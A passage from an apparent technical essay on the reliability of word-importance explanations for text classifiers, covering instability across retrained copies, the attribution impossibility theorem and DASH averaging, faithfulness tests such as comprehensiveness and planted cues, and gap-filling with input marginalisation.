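Other studies disagree about how much retraining matters. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that new starting values had a limited effect on the scores, which was larger for longer sentences. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, found much larger changes. They trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French encoder with 110 million parameters, to distinguish news from opinion articles. The best 100 copies had accuracies between 95.4 and 96.6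 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant on their test set. For two short news texts, the correlations between the copies' explanations were only about 0.15 and 0.40.

One example is a news report about a parliamentary motion, which three copies of the classifier labelled correctly. The explanations for two copies highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third's highlighted "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader would conclude from the first two explanations that the classifier recognises a style of writing, but from the third that it recognises a topic.

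How much retraining changes an explanation depends on what the classifier has to learn. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a classifier on each of several datasets and kept sets of equally accurate ones. They measured the correlation between each copy's explanation and the average explanation of the others. When one class of ten-word sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James", the explanations were almost perfectly stable. Shuffling the words in every sentence made them slightly less stable.

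The larger drop came when they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Stability for that class fell to around 0.7. This is a correlation with an average, which is higher than the correlation between two individual copies, here only about 0.5. A word ranking can't list a missing word, so it spreads the importance over the words that are present. The same problem would arise when a classifier labels a message harmless because it contains nothing threatening.

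The largest differences were between tasks. Explanations were more stable for classifiers that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, with 99.8 percent accuracy, than for those that separated news from opinion, with about 96 percent. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, though the texts in the two tasks also differed in length and language. If they are right, rankings are least stable where the classification depends on how words relate to one another, as with sarcasm or veiled threats. However, accuracy may be a poor guide to stability. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, found no association between the two in a large study of global rankings for tables of data.

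### Do the copies really rely on different words?

The two CamemBERT studies used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and assigns each token a share of it. The method involves no sampling, so the differences must come from retraining. But it depends on a network's internal workings, and two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Their explanations may differ even if they give identical outputs for every possible edit of a text.

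Ablation scores don't have this problem. Lin and colleagues point out that if two classifiers give the same output for every possible input, every removal-based method gives them the same scores. Retrained copies rarely agree that completely, however. Suppose their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on realistic texts, a replacement rule produces a realistic text with probability $q$, and all outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$. Then their outputs with only the words in $S$ known satisfy

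$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)| \le \varepsilon q + 2B(1-q)$$

For probabilities, $B$ is 1. If the copies agree to within 0.01 and every ablated text is realistic, their outputs on ablated texts also agree to within 0.01. If only half of the ablated texts are realistic, the limit on the difference between outputs is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Some of the instability in ablation scores may therefore arise because Premise 2 fails.

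### Why no single ranking can suit every copy

Two copies can also disagree because they use different words. Suppose two training runs on the scam data, where "gift" and "card" always appear together, produce the logits $-3+6\cdot\text{gift}$ and $-3+6\cdot\text{card}$. Both copies give the same output on every realistic message, returning 0.953 whenever the two words are present. Leave-one-out gives "gift" 0.905 and "card" zero in the first copy, and the reverse in the second.

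Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this kind of conflict into a theorem. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance score of feature $j$ in model $f$, where $f$ can be any model that the same training procedure might produce. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every $f$.
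- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work. The ranking only has to match the scores, whether or not the scores describe how the model reached its output.

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: whichever two features $j$ and $k$ we pick from a correlated group, training can produce one model, $f$, in which $j$ scores higher, and another, $f'$, in which $k$ does. Now imagine a ranking with all three properties. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it ranks $j$ above $k$ for $f'$ as well. But to be faithful to $f'$, it must rank $k$ above $j$. This is a contradiction, so no such ranking exists.

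The proof is deliberately simple, and it amounts to saying that one fixed list can't match two conflicting lists. What matters in practice is how often training produces such conflicts. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither, Caraker and colleagues show that each comes out on top half the time. Words in real text are rarely that similar. For other pairs, let $\Delta$ be the average gap between the two features' scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap across copies. The share of copies that reverse the average order is roughly

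$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 31 percent if the gap is half of $\sigma$, 16 percent if they are equal, and 2 percent if the gap is twice $\sigma$. Correlated features therefore swap places often only if they also matter about equally. In a dataset from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

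### Averaging over copies and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ copies with different seeds and averages each feature's scores:

$$\bar\varphi_j=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

In the scam example, if there were equally many copies of each kind, both words would average about 0.45, and DASH would report a tie. For other pairs, DASH divides the average gap by the gap's standard error and treats the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96. The conditional rule gives "gift" and "card" equal scores in each copy without averaging. But Caraker and colleagues argue that the rule doesn't remove the problem in general, because features with equal causal effects can still swap places between copies.

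DASH needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ copies to keep reversals below 5 percent. That is 11 copies if the gap is half of $\sigma$, but about 120 if it is 0.15 of $\sigma$, as it is for the perimeter and area of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset. Single copies reversed the order of these two measurements 45 percent of the time, and averages of 25 copies did so 30 percent of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals for averages of 50 copies, but they had only 50 copies, so they probably had just one average to check. By their formula, independent averages of 50 copies would still reverse the order about 14 percent of the time.

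A tie can therefore mean that two features are equally important or that the researchers trained too few copies to separate them. Readers need to know the number of copies to interpret a tie.

Retraining a small encoder many times is practical. Bogaert and colleagues needed about eight minutes to train each copy of CamemBERT, so 25 copies would take a little over three hours on one graphics card. A company that prompts a provider's language model can't retrain it. The nearest equivalents would be rewording the prompt or switching to the provider's next model, and these retraining studies cover neither.

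### How much of the evidence comes from text

Caraker and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on tables of data. These include the survey that produced their headline figure, which found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. For the text experiment in an appendix, they trained 50 copies of a classifier based on decision trees on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. They represented each post as a bag of words, which records how prominent each word is and ignores word order. The top word was unstable in 60 percent of the documents, and the top three were unstable in 91 percent.

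The theorem may not explain this result. Only two pairs of words swapped places in more than 10 percent of the copies, and the worst pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of just 0.37. Perhaps many words in a document have such similar scores that small differences between copies change which word ranks first.

Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with five seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. In ten test sentences, 14.5 percent of neighbouring word pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad", but whole rankings had an average correlation of 0.96. They call this evidence only suggestive, because attention weights don't meet the assumptions behind their more detailed results.

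The balance between sampling noise and retraining may also differ for text. For a neural network trained on the breast cancer data, rerunning KernelSHAP made 11 percent of feature pairs unstable, while retraining made 87 percent unstable. But that dataset has only 30 features, and for a review of 200 words, sampling noise could be a much larger part of the total instability.

The theorem concerns global importance, which is averaged over a dataset. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are at least as unstable on average, because averaging reduces noise without changing the gap between features. But the gap varies from text to text. In the threat about lunch, "kill" is 0.56 ahead of "you", so only a very different copy would reverse their order, while "again" and "Touch" are 0.01 apart and could easily swap.

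### Does it matter what other copies would do?

A platform could object that it uses only one copy of its classifier. If that copy responds to "gift" and ignores "card", a ranking with "gift" first is correct, regardless of how other copies behave. The averaged ranking would show both words as equally important, which is false of the classifier that flagged the sender's message. Caraker and colleagues accept much of this. They describe DASH as a way to explain what a type of model tends to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend using that model's own scores, with a warning about instability.

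Bogaert and colleagues consider a person on trial who faces an automated judgment. If that judgment could come with many explanations that look very different to people, and nothing in the training procedure favours one over another, they argue that giving the person a single explanation would be at least partly arbitrary, however plausible it was. Caraker and colleagues simulated a similar problem with loans. Among 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2 percent would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 copies of the model. The simulation split income into five correlated parts, such as salary and bonus, which made the main reason likely to switch from one part to another.

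The platform is right about what caused the decision. Averaging over other classifiers can't correct an accurate account of this one, and it can introduce errors. But people also use a reason to infer the rules, compare their treatment with that of others, and decide what to change the next time they write. A sender who learns to avoid "gift" gains nothing if the classifier retrained next month responds to "card". For these purposes, the ranking needs to hold across retraining, or the person needs to know that it doesn't.

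Differences caused by sampling noise can't be defended this way, because the platform's classifier is the same in both runs of KernelSHAP. If the top word changes between runs, at least one of the rankings is a poor estimate of the quantity it was meant to measure.

Most of these retraining studies compare explanations only for texts to which the copies assign the same label. When one copy labels a message a threat and an equally accurate copy does not, the random seed has helped determine the outcome. The sender then has grounds to challenge the decision, even if the ranking describes the deployed copy perfectly.

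## How rankings are tested, and what the tests can show

Premise 5 is that someone has checked the ranking against independent evidence. This is difficult because nobody has a list of the words a neural network relied on. Most researchers therefore test a ranking by removing the top-ranked words and running the classifier again. If the ranking came from leave-one-out, this test may only repeat the original measurement. For example, deleting "kill" from the threat about lunch will lower the probability by 0.77 again.

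### Seven tests

Let $\hat y$ be the label that the classifier gives the full text $x$, let $f_{\hat y}$ be the probability of that label, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ top-ranked words. Two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x\setminus T_k) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the top-ranked words lowers the classifier's confidence, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency measures how much confidence falls when the classifier receives only those words, so a lower score is better. Hase and colleagues average each score over removing or keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens. A deletion curve plots the classifier's output as a program removes words one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. A faster drop gives a better score.

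The first of the other four tests, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), comes from Hooker and colleagues. It removes the top-ranked part of every training and test input, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. A test of agreement with human highlights compares the top-ranked words with the ones people marked as evidence. Weight randomisation replaces some or all of the classifier's trained weights with random numbers and checks that the ranking changes. In a planted-cue test, a researcher ties a chosen word to a label and checks that the word ranks first.

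| Test | What it holds fixed | What could fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The classifier and the remaining words | Redundant words that keep the output high; a fall caused by damaged text |
| Sufficiency | The classifier and the top words | A fragment that makes the classifier confident for no good reason |
| Deletion curve | The classifier and the order of removal | The label the classifier happens to give nearly empty texts |
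| ROAR | The training procedure | A new model that makes do with other words, or reads the label from the pattern of gaps |
| Human highlights | The text and the words people chose | A classifier that uses different words from people |
| Weight randomisation | The text and the explanation method | A method that returns noise, which always changes |
| Planted cues | The rule that links the cue to the label | A cue that is easier to find than natural ones |

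ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a retrained model instead of the original. If the scam classifier uses only "gift" and a researcher removes that word from every message, the retrained model will learn to use "card" and be just as accurate, so the correct ranking will look wrong. As Hase and colleagues note, ROAR also needs a large set of explanations, so it can't check the ranking for a single disputed decision.

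Weight randomisation is more useful when a method fails than when it passes, because a method that returned random rankings would always pass. A failure, such as that of Zafar and colleagues' gradient rankings, is evidence only that the method poorly explains the layers the test randomised.

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, and a developer can raise it without making the explanation more faithful. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers with a penalty for top-layer attention that differed from human highlights. They scored agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and random scores get about 50. Agreement for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. For gradient times input, applied to the same classifiers, it stayed at about 51, and for ALTI, a method that follows information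 through all the layers, it rose only from 59.0 to 64.5. They conclude that the training changed the top layer's attention but had little effect on which words the classifier relied on.

They could also make the other methods agree with people by driving a penalty on the attention in every layer close to its minimum. But this lowered the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) from 94.4 to 91.1. The unconstrained classifier had probably been getting useful evidence from words that people don't highlight, so a faithful ranking of the words behind its decisions ought to disagree with people about those words.

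### When the test repeats the method

Tests that remove words have the same weaknesses as ablation scores. For example, removal can produce texts unfamiliar to the classifier, and redundant words can hide each other's effects. These tests also favor methods that remove words in the same way. If a test removes one word, no ranking can beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, because leave-one-out by definition ranks first the word whose removal lowers the classifier's score the most.

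The fraud filter that treats "wire" and "transfer" as interchangeable shows how little such a victory means. For the message that contains "wire", "transfer" and "urgent", leave-one-out ranks "urgent" first, and Shapley values rank "wire" and "transfer" first. The scores on the probability are:

| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, one word removed | 0.041 | 0 | Leave-one-out |
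| Comprehensiveness, two words removed | 0.041 | 0.724 | Shapley values |
| Sufficiency, one word kept | 0.724 | 0.041 | Shapley values |
| Sufficiency, two words kept | 0 | 0.041 | Leave-one-out |

Each method wins twice, and the winner depends on how many words the tester removes or keeps. The filter and the rankings are the same in every row.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, raise the concern that researchers may be validating one explanation with another. This is a risk even when the method and the test aren't identical. Hase and colleagues hid words with an attention mask both to compute LIME's scores and to run their tests. On SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness was 82 points out of 100, while Integrated Gradients, which never runs the classifier on texts with hidden words, got 34. Some of that gap may exist only because LIME was fitted to the same kind of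 masked text that the test used.

In an experiment by Delaunay, two tests ranked the same methods in opposite orders. In each emergency note, one or two sentences described the clinical signs that determined the correct level of urgency. The table shows the results for the model Tev1-0.8B when it chose among three levels.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Top words inside the clinical signs |
|---|---|---|
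| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 55–56% |
| LIME | 0.464 | 50–52% |
| KernelSHAP, two versions | 0.446–0.453 | 48–49% |
| Random order | 0.056 | 33% |

(The percentages also cover a yes-or-no version of the question.)

Leave-one-out had the lowest comprehensiveness of the real methods but was the best at finding the clinical signs. Delaunay suggests that deleting a key medical phrase has a direct effect, while Shapley values spread the credit over the words around it. Neither column shows which method is most faithful. The clinical signs are the right reasons for a decision, but this small model classified only 64 percent of the notes correctly and may have used other words even when it was right. Both tests clearly separate all the methods from a random order, so they are better at detecting worthless rankings than at choosing between reasonable ones.

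Test results also depend on how words are removed. When Delaunay replaced words with "[MASK]" instead of deleting them, the best method's lead over a random order on pairs of sentences shrank from 0.47 to 0.30. Which method scores better can reverse when a test replaces words with ones chosen by BERT instead of deleting them.

### Random search against LIME

Hase and colleagues also compared LIME with random search, which does not score words. It draws random sets of words of the permitted size, computes the test score for each set, and returns the best one. Every method had the same limit on classifier runs per explanation, typically 1,000, counting both forward and backward runs. The table shows the results for ordinary BERT classifiers, in percentage points of confidence.

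| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | 52.0 | 55.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | 39.8 | 35.3 |

The comparison was repeated with classifiers that had also been trained on ablated texts, for a total of ten comparisons. On sufficiency, LIME did worse than random search in nine of the ten. The gaps were large only on SNLI, at 21.5 and 11.7 points, and were under 3 points in the other seven. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better than random search in seven of the ten.

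Part of this result is a valid criticism of LIME, which is a poor way to find the few words that best preserve a prediction. LIME fits one additive model and ranks the words once, so its best set of four words must contain its best set of two. Random search can choose an entirely new set for each size, and it can find words that preserve the prediction only in combination.

But random search also chose its answers by their test scores, an advantage that no explanation method should need. A 20-token text has only 20 single tokens and 190 pairs, so 1,000 runs can cover nearly all of them. This probably explains why the gap was so large on SNLI, where the texts are short.

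The negative scores are another reason for doubt. A sufficiency of −17.1 means the chosen fragments made the classifier 17.1 points more confident than the full texts did. Words that account for a decision should restore the original confidence, and it's hard to see why exceeding it should count as a better explanation. Some of the extra confidence may be legitimate, if the missing words were evidence against the label. But a search through hundreds of fragments will also find some that make the classifier overconfident. When SNLI classifiers were trained on ablated texts, random search's sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4, which suggests many of the earlier successes depended on unfamiliar input.

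Hase and colleagues recommend training classifiers on ablated texts and then using a more efficient search, which consistently beat random search. They consider it safe to optimise the test scores when classifiers are trained this way. This training removes much of the unfamiliarity, but if a program picks words because they score well on a test, a good score on that test is not independent evidence, and someone would have to check the words in another way.

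### Two toxicity classifiers with the same accuracy

Some researchers have used these scores to compare classifiers, on the assumption that a classifier with higher scores is easier to explain. Crothers and colleagues show why this can go wrong. They ranked the tokens of a text with Integrated Gradients and replaced them, starting from the top, with a token that stands for an unknown word. They stopped when the label changed. If this took $c_i$ of the $n_i$ tokens in text $i$, then over $K$ texts

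$$\text{fidelity} = 1-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

If the label never changes, the text contributes zero, however good its ranking is. For two classifiers that detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, the results (in percent) were:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Texts whose label never changed | 9 | 86 |

The classifiers are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. This seems to be because about 91 percent of the comments in the dataset are not toxic. Removing words from a non-toxic comment almost never makes it toxic, so a good classifier should keep the same label however many words are removed. RoBERTa mostly kept the same label, and Crothers and colleagues argue that its low fidelity may be a sign of robustness.

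BERT's label changes are harder to justify. It changed its label on 91 percent of the texts, although only about 9 percent of comments are toxic, so it must usually have switched from "not toxic" to "toxic" as the unknown-word tokens accumulated. These switches look like missingness bias, and they raised the fidelity score.

We can also use the averages to roughly compare the texts whose labels did change. RoBERTa's fidelity of 11.8 comes entirely from 14 percent of the texts, so those must average about 84, which means that replacing a sixth of their tokens was enough, on average, to change their labels. For BERT, the corresponding average is 33, which means replacing two-thirds of the tokens. On this measure, RoBERTa's rankings look much better than BERT's. However, the two groups contain different texts, and RoBERTa's may be largely toxic comments with one obvious insult.

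A sensible ranking can get the worst possible score even on a text with a clear sentiment. In an example from Crothers and colleagues, a classifier labelled a phrase from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", positive with 99 percent confidence. Integrated Gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing all three lowered the confidence to 72 percent, but replacing more words raised it again, to 95 percent when only "words" was left. The label never changed, so the phrase contributed nothing to fidelity.

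Fidelity can also change greatly when the explanation method stays the same. On another set of online comments, BERT's fidelity was 10.3. After further training on texts whose spelling had been altered by an attack, its fidelity on ordinary comments was 80.5. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such tests can compare explanations of one classifier but not the explainability of different classifiers. If a company advertises its moderation system as more explainable because it has a higher fidelity score, the score may only mean that the system reacts more strongly to missing words.

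### Removing words at random according to their scores

Some tests use the size of each word's score, not just its rank. In the soft-masking tests that Huang and Chan examine, a program first scales the scores to between 0 and 1. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each word with that probability. It repeats this many times and measures how far the language model's output distribution moves, relative to the effect of replacing the whole text with zeros. Higher values are better on both measures.

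The sufficiency test gives an unfair advantage to methods with higher average scores, because it keeps more words for them. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132. Three gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, kept 18 to 21 words and had a sufficiency below 0.09. The test therefore rated random scores as a better explanation of the model than Integrated Gradients.

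Huang and Chan correct this by making every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. They raise all the scores for a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, suppose a method gives three words scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\pi$ is one half. With $\alpha=0.417$, the scores become 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38, which average 0.5 and keep their order. The test then uses 19 values of $\pi$ between 0.05 and 0.95 and summarises the results as the area under a curve.

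With the correction, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, though no method was best for both. The results for comprehensiveness were less encouraging. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the highest average for both models, but for one of them its average was only 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. For that model, the plain gradient and gradient times input did slightly worse than random.

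For the other model, Grad-ELLM had a larger lead, 0.919 to 0.779, but it depended on one of the five datasets, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 there, and random scores got 1.888. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55, behind two other methods at about 0.57. Scores above 1 are also suspicious, because they mean that removing some of the text changed the output more than removing all of it. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the model still has to process embeddings of zeros.

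Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. This is a problem for anyone who shows users just the top few words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context to work properly.

### Cues with a known answer

Planted cues come closest to the independent check that Premise 5 requires. Sarpong and Commey point out that planted cues give researchers a known answer about what the model relies on, which human highlights can't.

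In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added special tokens to the vocabulary of text classifiers, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled each copy by a fixed rule. These copies made the training data 20 percent larger. Under the simplest rule, a single token determined the label. Under another, that token counted only if a second special token was also present. Under a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

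They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts whose labels depended only on a rule, the classifiers were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while copies trained on the original data got 50 percent, no better than guessing. Without this check, a low-ranked cue could mean either that the method missed it or that the classifier never used it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity in their tests on tables of data by building small networks by hand, so they know for certain how the networks work.

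The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method put at the top, as a share of the number that belonged there. The figures are averages over three datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
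| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, average of the rates | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME, 3,000 ablated texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

(Integrated Gradients starts from mask tokens for BERT and from zeros for the LSTM.)

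The norm of the gradient is nearly perfect for BERT, where gradient times input is poor, but for the LSTM, gradient times input is much better than the norm. A method's success on one kind of network is weak evidence that it will work on another. The evidence is also limited because Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once. A method that works for single tokens may not work for pairs.

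Small details of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. The first two rows use the same gradient and differ only in how they combine its hundreds of rates into one score. Hase and colleagues found that the plain gradient did much worse than other methods on their removal tests, but they summed the rates, which ranks words in the same order as averaging them. Their result may be weak evidence about the version that works best here.

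Delaunay planted cues without any training, by instructing the model to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if the note contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When the note contained one code word, all four methods ranked it first every time. When it contained three and any one was enough, leave-one-out put 64 percent of them in the top three places, and LIME put 57 percent there. Leave-one-out's result is surprisingly high, because under a strict rule, deleting one of the three should change nothing. The model's confidence probably still rose a little with each extra code word. An auditor could use this kind of test on a deployed language model without retraining it, if the model follows the rule. Tev1-0.8B followed it in only about a third of the cases.

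Planted cues are usually simpler than natural ones. Bastings and colleagues defend theirs by pointing to classifiers that ignore most of a film review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", but that cue depends on several tokens and their order. An invented token that always determines the label is simpler because BERT had nothing else to learn about it. "Kill" appears in threats, jokes and news reports, usually alongside other evidence, so the classifier's reliance on it may be weaker and harder to detect.

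Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, considered earlier planted cues extreme and used actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. When about 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained these names, inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent. They then compared that name's scores with those of random names in the same positions. LIME distinguished the planted name from the random ones better than Integrated Gradients did, which agrees with the BERT results above. Their own method, which traces the output of particular attention heads back to the words, did about as well as LIME but needed one run of the model instead of 3,000.

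The fall in accuracy shows that the name influenced many decisions, but GPT-2 still classified more than half of those positive reviews correctly. For any one review, nobody knows whether the name should rank first, third or tenth. With Bastings and colleagues' invented tokens, the correct rank is clear for every text, but the texts are less like those a platform has to classify.

Such tests also focus on words that are present. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used pairs of sentences that differed by a known change in sentiment. Attribution scores for features inside GPT-2 detected inserted sentiment with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but deleted sentiment with a score of only 0.52. Word rankings probably have even more trouble with deletions, because they can't list a missing word.

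A method that misses a planted cue that determines every label is unlikely to find a subtle one, so failing the test is a good reason to reject the method for that kind of classifier. Passing is less informative, because it shows that the method can find one dominant cue, but not that the second, third and fourth words in a moderator's ranking are in the right order.

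## Attempts to repair ablation scores

Most doubts about ablation scores arise because classifiers don't learn to handle ablated texts in ordinary training. Researchers have tried filling the gaps with natural words, training classifiers on texts with gaps, and correcting the output afterwards. A useful repair has to work on text and produce scores that still describe the classifier that made the decision.

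### Filling the gaps with likely words

A comma can seem important just because ablation replaced it with a strange token. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a classifier is 97.9 percent confident that "It's also, clearly, great fun" is positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers its confidence to 89.0 percent.

Their method, input marginalisation, uses BERT to suggest words for the gap and averages the classifier's output over them:

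$$\bar f(x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w\mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, $p(w\mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for word $w$ in the gap, and $f(x_{-i}, w)$ is the classifier's output with $w$ filled in. The average of these outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities, is the conditional value function for a text with one missing word, except that it uses BERT's probabilities instead of the true ones. The score is the log-odds of $f(x)$ minus the log-odds of this average. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but this barely affects the average because BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002.

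One method compares a word with its likely alternatives instead of deleting it. In a negative review, "bit" scored below zero because it softened "disappointing", whereas a word such as "very" would have strengthened it. Simply deleting "bit" did not reveal this effect.

On 700 sentences from film reviews, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for replacement with an unknown-word token, and 0.528 for replacement with padding. These differences are small, and the test favoured input marginalisation because both replace words with BERT's suggestions.

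### Why predictable words score near zero

Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, and the classifier's average output over the other candidates is $r$. Then

$$\bar f(x_{-i}) = q f(x) + (1-q)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)-\bar f(x_{-i}) = (1-q)\big(f(x)-r\big)$$

If BERT gives the missing word a probability $q$ of 1, the score is zero regardless of how the classifier uses the word. The score on the log-odds is also zero, because the average equals the original output.

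Replacing a removed word with a language model's prediction can give misleading scores. In the scam classifier's data, "gift" and "card" always appear together, so a good language model will put "gift" back when it is removed. "Gift" then scores zero, even though it is the only word the classifier reacts to.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in real texts. In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons, BERT predicted "hot" with probability 0.9997 and "air" with probability 0.988, given the rest of the sentence. Both words scored near zero, even though people had marked them as important. The scores stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times.

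BERT's first choice was the missing word 49 percent of the time in film reviews and 65 percent in much longer passages. When it was right, it gave the word an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that a correctly predicted word can score at most about 0.19. This limit applies to typical scores measured as changes in probability, but input marginalisation uses log-odds. If BERT gives the original word a probability $q$ of 0.81 and the classifier's output falls from 0.999 to 0 for every other candidate, the log-odds (in base 2) still fall from about 10 to 2. Words that BERT finds likely can therefore still get high scores.

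A score of zero is defensible as a measure of what a word adds to its context, since "hot" adds little if the reader could have guessed it. But a moderator would probably take it to mean that the classifier ignored the word. Pham and colleagues considered leaving the original word out of the average. However, when BERT is nearly certain of that word, the remaining candidates are all implausible, so the texts become unnatural again.

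### Comparing natural replacement with deletion

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalisation with leave-one-out on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. They used film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences (e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human highlights) and questions about passages of around 300 tokens (MultiRC). Their six tests, not all run on every dataset, were two deletion curves, two retraining tests, agreement with human highlights, and weight randomisation.

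The deletion curves show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the area under the curve for deleting the top-ranked 20 percent of tokens, and a lower area is better.

| Dataset and test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out, padding | Leave-one-out, unknown-word token | Leave-one-out, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
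| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Leave-one-out with deletion ranks first when the test deletes words. Input marginalisation ranks last on that test but first when BERT replaces the words instead. The pattern on SST-2 was the same when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words. Each method ranks first on the test that repeats its own operation, so we can't use either test to decide which method is better.

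The retraining tests avoid some of this bias. The next table shows the retrained classifiers' percentage accuracy on SST-2, where lower is better. The last two columns show LIME in its usual form and in a version that fills every gap with BERT's most likely word.

| Top-ranked words | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation | LIME | LIME with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% deleted | 74.6 | 76.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
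| 20% deleted | 68.9 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| 30% deleted | 67.9 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| 10% replaced by BERT | 76.8 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 74.1 |
| 20% replaced by BERT | 72.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 70.4 |
| 30% replaced by BERT | 67.6 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

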